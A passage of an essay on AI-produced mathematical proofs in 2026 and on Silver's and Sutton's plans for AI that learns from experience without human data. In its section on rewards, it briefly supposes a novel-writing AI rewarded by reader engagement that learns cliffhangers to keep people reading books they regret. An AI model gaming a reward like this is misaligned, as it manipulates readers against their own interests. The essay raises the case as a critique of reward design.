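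Human researchers at OpenAI steered this effort. After hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they told some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

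The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which matters because humans had devised the strategy they used. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into one that reaches infinite speed. The force driving each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so the result did not meet the prize conditions. OpenAI's agents found a cascade of layers whose combined force stays smooth. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who also used AI, had meanwhile done the same for frictionless fluids.

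Few people learned much from the proof at first. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it is very hard to get any understanding from the proof's 166 pages.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. It soon withdrew three, and Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company had given one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, which told it to present a full solution even if the problem was open. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so the model succeeded on fewer than one problem in ten. A typical result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. For most of these results, people gave the model little direction beyond choosing the problems.

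The most admired result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The von Mangoldt sum gives every prime *p*, and every power of *p*, the weight log *p*, and adds up the weights of all such numbers up to *X*. The sum stays close to *X*. For example, it is 94.0 for *X* = 100 and 996.7 for *X* = 1,000. How far it can differ from *X* depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers. If no zero has a real part above θ, the difference is at most about *X*^θ, apart from slowly growing factors. Nobody had proved that condition for any θ below 1. OpenAI's model proved it for θ = 7/8. For *X* = 1 trillion, that limits the difference to the order of 32 billion, while the full Riemann hypothesis, with θ = ½, would limit it to the order of a million.

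Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human would have received an instant Fields Medal for this proof (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). The mathematician Jon Keating judged that it combined familiar ideas. Both can be right, since people have won Fields Medals for combining familiar ideas in ways nobody else could. A second manuscript proves the weaker bound of 11/12. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton (2026) notes that this manuscript drew on techniques Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed earlier. According to the same article, OpenAI departed from its standard procedure for the zeta function, so the common prompt alone did not produce this result.

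### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude vetted 650 ideas with the help of 60 subordinate agents, and none of them worked. It then reached a different result: at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly ½. The previous record was 41.6%. The paper (Claude, 2026) lists Claude as its author and credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Maynard told Scientific American that none of these approaches offered a path to proving the hypothesis.

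HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises the timeline in Alpöge's four-page note. According to the note, his work began in earnest on 6 October, and he and Claude tried various methods for more than five weeks. The breakthrough came on 15 November, and a day later they had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions.

The note, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, is also the main evidence of who did what. Alpöge writes that he chose the approach, combining two different ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and found the right setting in which to imitate them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

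The argument was modeled on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method limits the number of points by constructing a function that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for 10 of them, there are at most 10 points. Calculus can detect the repeats. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a repeated zero at 3, so its derivative is also zero there. But whole numbers have no derivatives, which for decades was an obstacle to copying the argument.

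Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repeat. A theta lift is an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √*X* lifts for a von Mangoldt sum up to *X*. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there had been tens of such moments.

Alpöge's account has limits because he works for the company that sells Claude and, as he admits in a footnote, isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he based his description of those parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". His modesty makes the account more credible in one respect, since he could easily have claimed more of the proof for himself. But his lack of expertise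 also means that nobody could explain the whole proof when he released it.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Alpöge published a Lean proof without a paper, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Software could check the proof, so people only had to read the short statement at the end and make sure it was the right one.

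HeadTopics describes how a checker named Sutherland went about it.

- He compiled all the files without errors.
- He ran independently written proof checkers. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. A third stopped at five files because they exceeded its limit on computation steps, and accepted them once he raised the limit.
- He confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's standard library defines it.
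- He confirmed that the proof rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not quietly assume what it was meant to prove.

Others in the Lean community joined in. By 21 November, the day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its library had certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. To guard against malicious code in the files, the volunteers checked an exported copy that could not run anything.

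By contrast, Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a 940-page proof. He had shared the manuscript with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it when Alpöge's proof had passed every check. By his own account, Masullo's manuscript had a number of problems. If he fixes them, the first proof will still have come from a machine, but he will have shown that people can prove the result without AI.

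### What people had expected

Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Understanding AI reports both forecasts. In March, Tao had told Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

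One surprise doesn't prove that a 10% forecast was wrong, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI. In April, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, included the unit distance problem in a list of the ten best, partly to show that not all of Erdős's problems were easy. He expected AI to make progress on some of the ten eventually, and was surprised when it solved this one a month later. Gowers came closer when he bet in May that progress would not level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

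### Where the ability came from

These results refute the ceiling argument for any system whose training only begins with human data. Pretraining on human text did not stop the models from proving what no human had proved. It may well have been necessary, since the unit distance proof drew on several distant fields that the models had learned from human writing. Silver and Sutton's claim that agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" can still be true only if it is limited to agents trained by imitation alone, and none of these models were.

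The contributions of the other ingredients are much harder to estimate. The evidence is best for search. OpenAI reran the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation, and at the highest setting the model succeeded about half the time. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, compared OpenAI's curve with what separate attempts would achieve using the same total computation. Longer reasoning did better, so the model was doing more than trying repeatedly until it got lucky. Rybin estimates that the successful run cost less than $100.

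Search can also make up for a weaker model. *Stellar Colosseum*, a system from September 2026, organises many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and passes partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that after 15 rounds without internet access, the system arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's unit distance proof. However, its developers had a hint, because they already knew that the conjecture was false and therefore that the problem was worth 15 rounds.

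Human direction ranged from almost none, in most of the October results, to Alpöge choosing the whole approach. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis under Sumner's guidance and succeeded under Alpöge's. This suggests that expert guidance helps, but Claude may also have improved between the two attempts. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not specify which version of Claude was used.

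The contribution of reinforcement learning is the hardest to judge, because the companies have published little about training. OpenAI describes the unit distance model as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. In a 2025 Scientific American interview about an earlier mathematics model, OpenAI researchers named reinforcement learning and longer thinking time as parts of the method, but didn't say how much either had added. Giving a base model the same problems and a great many attempts would test whether trial and error gave the models new abilities or only made them more reliable. Only OpenAI could run this experiment, because outsiders have no access to the model.

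The companies are more open about search than about training. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning, though no outside expert has seen the original. For Navier–Stokes, it gave the number of agents, messages and tokens. For the October release, it disclosed the number of problems and the average computation, but not the name of the model. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked for the model's name and the prompts, according to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*. Tao complains in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that companies rarely reveal failed approaches, which often lead to later discoveries. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that mathematicians should adopt the rule of experimental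 science and that anyone who proves something with AI agents should publish the training data, the prompts and their dates along with the proof.

### Whose idea was it?

Woit's proposal came a day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when it was unclear whether OpenAI's model had benefited from its rivals' work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, throughout their project. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on these sessions. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster learned the model had not looked up user data, but got no answer about training. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but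 thought this unlikely. It also pointed out that the proofs differ significantly.

Even without private data, it is hard to trace which of a model's ideas came from earlier work. Wood found ideas in the unit distance proof that closely resembled published ones the model had not cited. Colleagues would assume that a human author had come up with the ideas independently, but they can't assume the same of a model trained on most of the published literature.

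When an AI proves a famous conjecture, at least the result is clearly new, because anyone who had proved it earlier would almost certainly have announced it. It is harder to tell whether a discovery is new when nobody was publicly looking for it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. The team had shared this work with Claude.

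CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If so, the agents probably found the system independently, but they were not the first. A search of the published literature could not have revealed the earlier discovery, and the question came up only because someone who had made the same discovery recognised it in the news.

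## Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab: plans to do without human data

The models behind the proofs of 2026 all began by learning from human text. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, have each founded a company to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience. Neither company had shown a general system by early December 2026, so the case for this approach still rests on arguments and older programs.

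### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026), he wants to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round (a startup's first major funding) in European history. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that six people had joined by September with the title of cofounder, including four of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind. Sovereign AI, a British government investment programme, has also backed the company. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that in June the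 company chose Google Cloud to supply its processors.

As Huang and Lin describe it, Ineffable's plan uses no pretraining on human text. Silver's earlier programs practised on games and formal mathematics, where trials take so little compute that a program can run millions of them. Ineffable would need far richer simulated worlds to give a general learner that much practice.

Part of Silver's motive is scientific. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, quotes him as saying that giving a system human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. That is a good reason to study systems that learn without human data, but it doesn't suggest that they will outperform language models.

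As evidence that they will, Silver (2025) cited the DeepMind systems AlphaZero, AlphaProof and DiscoRL in *The Era of Experience*, a talk in Cambridge. DiscoRL discovered reinforcement learning algorithms better than any that people had designed. AlphaProof started from human text and proofs, so it supports reinforcement learning but not the plan to start without human data. The other two learned in settings where a computer could score every trial.

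Ineffable itself seems to have published no paper or result so far.

### Oak Lab

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Tech Roundup* (2026). Both had worked at Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

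The lab's guiding idea is the big world hypothesis, which Sutton explains in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, one of Ineffable's investors. The world is always far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. A language model can't adapt like this because its weights normally stay fixed after training.

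Sutton calls any simulation of the world "microscopic" for the same reason. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that self-driving companies train largely in simulators, Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they didn't match real roads. He wants agents to build and correct their own simulators. Javed's criticism also applies to Ineffable if it relies on simulated worlds that people design.

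Continual learning is hard because a network that trains on new examples tends to overwrite what it knew. Standard training changes each weight by

step size × error × input

Suppose a program predicts how late a bus will be by adding one weight if it is raining and another if a coin landed heads. Both weights start at 0. On a rainy day, the coin lands heads and the bus is 4 minutes late. With a step size of 0.1 for both, each weight rises by 0.4, so heads now adds as much to the predicted delay as rain does.

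Oak Lab's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, learns a separate step size for each weight. The step size grows if successive corrections to the weight point in the same direction, and shrinks if they cancel out. After many days, the step size might be 0.2 for the rain and 0.001 for the coin. The same late bus would then add 0.8 to the rain's weight and 0.004 to the coin's. Small step sizes also protect old knowledge from new examples. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that in the lab's tests the algorithm learned the real pattern where standard training picked up noise.

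Sutton also relies on continual backpropagation, which he and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It keeps adding new units with random weights so that the network stays varied enough to keep learning. These algorithms are parts of a larger design. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by Sutton, describes an agent that would also set its own subtasks, learn models of their outcomes, and plan with those models.

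Sutton says that no program yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it, but MuZero did this in games. Javed makes the narrower claim that no program does this with abstractions it discovered itself, which may still be right.

Oak Lab is much less opposed to human data than Ineffable is. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed doesn't object to any amount of pretraining if the model keeps learning afterward. He would still train a new model from scratch, because the new algorithms have to learn the step sizes along with the weights.

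### The case against human data

One argument is that human text is running out. Sutton says the internet is finite and the world is massively bigger than everything people have stored there. Javed says generating more text by computer doesn't solve the problem, because human experts have to decide which generated data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echo, as a bat does, for example, somebody would first have to work out what the right data looks like.

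Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, replies that most human data has not yet been used for training. He puts the training data of leading models at 100 to 200 terabytes and the world's digital data at about 180 zettabytes, roughly a billion times as much. Most of that data is private, including medical and company records. Much of it must also be video, copies and machine logs, so the ratio greatly exaggerates how much knowledge is left. Even so, developers could run out of public web pages without running out of human data.

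A second argument concerns shared errors. A language model trained only on text by people who believe that the Earth is flat would describe a flat Earth if it imitated them perfectly. Whether it could find the error depends on what those people measured. For example, they might have found that the noon sun is directly overhead in one city and 7.2 degrees from overhead in another, 800 kilometres to the north. These measurements fit both a round Earth with a distant sun and a flat Earth with a sun about 6,300 kilometres up.

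The two theories make clearly different predictions only at greater distances. At 8,000 kilometres, the sun should be 72 degrees from overhead on the round Earth and 52 degrees on the flat one. If a traveller's diary records the angle, the model has the evidence it needs, although imitation alone does little to train it to say so. If nobody has gone that far, reasoning about the two cities can't settle the question, and someone has to go there and measure the angle.

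Sutton's more fundamental objection is that language models have no goal. In his interview with Patel, he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and says predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world. He adds that these models don't predict the replies they get and don't change when a reply is unexpected.

Sutton is partly wrong about training. Transcripts contain both sides of a conversation, so a base model learns to predict replies as well, and every bad prediction changes its weights. He is right about what happens after training, when the weights stay fixed. But a model also trained with reinforcement learning has a reward to pursue, which gives it a goal by his own definition, so his objection applies to base models, not to the models that produced the proofs of 2026. In June, The Decoder reports, he argued that generative AI can't evaluate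 its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries, but a month earlier OpenAI's model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture.

Javed adds a mechanism to Sutton's claim that human knowledge locks researchers in. He argues that a new kind of learner will almost certainly perform worse than language models at first, and that a large company with a product to sell can't accept that, so it stays with what works now. This is plausible, and a good reason for a small lab to try something else. It explains why companies might miss a better method, but it doesn't show that the better method has to start without human data.

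### What a starting point is worth

Starting with imitation, as Patel wants, can greatly reduce the number of attempts reinforcement learning needs. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, with ten options at each step, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward.

| Chance of choosing the right option at each step | Average attempts until the first success |
|---|---|
| 10% (random choice) | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 |
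| 30% | 29 billion |
| 50% | 1 million |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |

At a billion attempts a second, the random learner would need about 3,000 years to succeed. A learner with an 80% chance of getting each step right succeeds once in 87 attempts, which makes it useless as an expert but is often enough for training to improve it. The skill it learns from people can therefore be quite mediocre.

The example is hard because the reward comes only at the end. If each correct step were confirmed, even the random learner would need only about 200 attempts. Sutton's answer to Patel is temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon. With this method, a chess program that captures a piece is rewarded immediately by a rise in its estimated chance of winning. But a learner has to base these estimates on real outcomes, and it has none before its first success.

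His better answer is that most of what an agent learns doesn't depend on reward, because every action shows it something about how the world works. Someone locked in an escape room learns which drawers open long before finding the way out. With a good enough model of the room, an agent could plan its escape instead of finding it by chance. This reduces the need for human examples, though in a big world the agent must still explore the parts that matter.

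DeepMind faced this problem with AlphaStar, which reached the level of top players in the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, because a learner that starts with random actions in StarCraft rarely finds a sensible strategy. Three of Ineffable's new cofounders worked on it with Silver. Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, relays a broader objection that deep reinforcement learning has only settled on good behaviour in small, constrained worlds such as simple video games. Reasoning models are an exception, since they work in the vast space of possible texts, but they started from human text.

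Sutton pointed to children and animals as evidence that imitation isn't needed. Nobody can tell a child which muscles to move to say "Paris", so the child has to find the sound by trying. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how culture accumulates. A person in the Arctic can't work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, and has to copy the elders before improving on their methods. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error.

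What a person learns from other people may be a small share of everything they learn, but the human performance that AI is supposed to surpass in medicine, engineering or mathematics consists largely of such knowledge. Squirrels live well without it, but they can't do the work in these fields.

Trask adds that even a baby doesn't start from nothing, because its brain is the product of evolution. He estimates that relearning what evolution found could take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, counting the neural activity of every organism that contributed, while current models use around 10²⁶. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take about 120 years.

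The estimate is too crude to rule anything out. Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and an animal's whole life contributed little more information than how many of its offspring survived. A designed algorithm can learn from every moment, as AlphaGo Zero did when it surpassed centuries of human Go in three days. But Go is far simpler than the real world and has exact rules. Nobody knows where between 10²⁶ and 10⁵⁰ the computation needed to start over in the real world falls, and Ineffable has not yet given outsiders a way to narrow that range.

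### Mathematics and the empirical world

When Patel pointed to models that solve olympiad problems, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case. Its rules are known, so finding a proof resembles planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". He makes the same point in the Sequoia Capital podcast about Go, where a program can compute what each move does, just as Lean determines what each step does to a proof.

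He is right that the two get their information from different sources. Computation alone cannot reveal what an untested drug does to a liver, so someone has to observe the effect.

A learner doesn't have to make the observations itself, though. Weather models learned from decades of measurements without acting on the atmosphere. Acting becomes necessary when the records don't contain the relevant case, or when they are misleading about cause and effect, as they were for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Even then, the system can propose an experiment and learn from someone else's report of the result.

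Parts of science are also closer to planning than Sutton's distinction suggests. Patel mentions in *Michael Nielsen* that Einstein claimed not to have heard of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which supposedly motivated special relativity, until after he had developed the theory. If so, he developed it largely by working out what accepted principles implied. A model trained on the physics of its time could in principle do the same, but one that learns without human data would first have to rediscover those principles.

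When an AI has to act in the world to learn, its mistakes can do serious damage. Harris reports on a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists, one of whom, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, described the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. An AI couldn't safely learn to control them by trial and error, because a single mistake would send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. The other physicist, Kyle Cranmer, added that physics already has theories that predict some quantities to many decimal places, so an AI that starts from nothing has little to gain there. Silver agreed that his method belongs in areas where mistakes are small enough to learn from. That rules out many real-world problems unless people first build a simulator or teach the system what to avoid.

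### Where would the rewards come from?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many important tasks there is no equivalent of winning at Go.

In medicine, the outcome is often clear but slow. Suppose 90% of patients survive five years on one drug and 92% on another. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 3,200 patients on each drug and at least five years to detect the difference reliably. Doctors can use a faster signal, such as whether a tumour shrinks. Like the chess program's estimate after a capture, this signal has to be checked against the slow outcomes, because a drug may shrink tumours without helping anyone live longer.

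Public policy has fewer trials and no agreed score. A central bank can't rerun a year with a different interest rate. Even if it could, people would disagree about how much unemployment is worth accepting to lower inflation. Experience can teach an agent what a policy does, but people have to decide how much each result counts.

In writing, the outcome is how readers respond to the text. An AI that writes novels could get a grounded reward, in Silver and Sutton's sense, from whether people finish the book or recommend it. It would still be learning from people, but from their reactions instead of their novels. It might also learn to use cliffhangers to keep people reading books they later regret having read. A learner without human text would first have to learn the language, which no physics simulation contains.

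Science seems a better fit because observations can eventually test a theory, but this can take centuries. Patel gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth moves around the sun. Athenians objected that the stars should then appear to shift over the year, and astronomers first measured this tiny shift in 1838. For two thousand years, an agent rewarded for matching the observed positions of the stars would have had reason to abandon the correct theory. Astronomers accepted it long before 1838, so they must have judged it in some other way.

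Javed suggests that a new way of looking at things can be judged by whether it generalises better and leads to better predictions. Sutton wants part of an agent's reward to come from its increasing understanding of its environment. Both ideas might let an agent recognise a good theory early. Neither is a verifier, because an agent can become better at predicting things that don't matter, and its own measure of understanding can be wrong.

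### What each side predicts

Both sides expect reinforcement learning to grow, so its growth will not decide the dispute. Silver and Sutton predict that experience will become the main source of improvement and far outgrow human data, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Patel also thinks that most future computation will go into learning from experience and that systems will need to learn on the job, but he expects them to start from language models. Many researchers at the large companies seem to expect the same, since The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that they think these models can still go a long way.

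The most informative experiment would train two copies of the same learner with the same amount of computation and the same rewards, but give only one of them human text at the start. The task would need to be outside games and formal mathematics.

| Result | Whom it would support |
|---|---|
| The copy without human text ends up clearly better | Silver, and Sutton's claim that human knowledge holds systems back |
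| Both reach the same level, but the copy with human text gets there much sooner | Patel |
| The copy without human text never gets going, even with far more computation | Trask |
| Whichever copy keeps learning after release wins, whatever it started from | Sutton and Javed's case for continual learning |

Sutton hopes Oak Lab will have a "massively superior" form of continual deep learning within a couple of years, around 2028. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware, but thinks five to ten years of progress and the right algorithms could be enough. Sutton expects hardware to become about 100 times more efficient in ten years, so by his reckoning such an agent should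 already be able to run on 2,000 watts.
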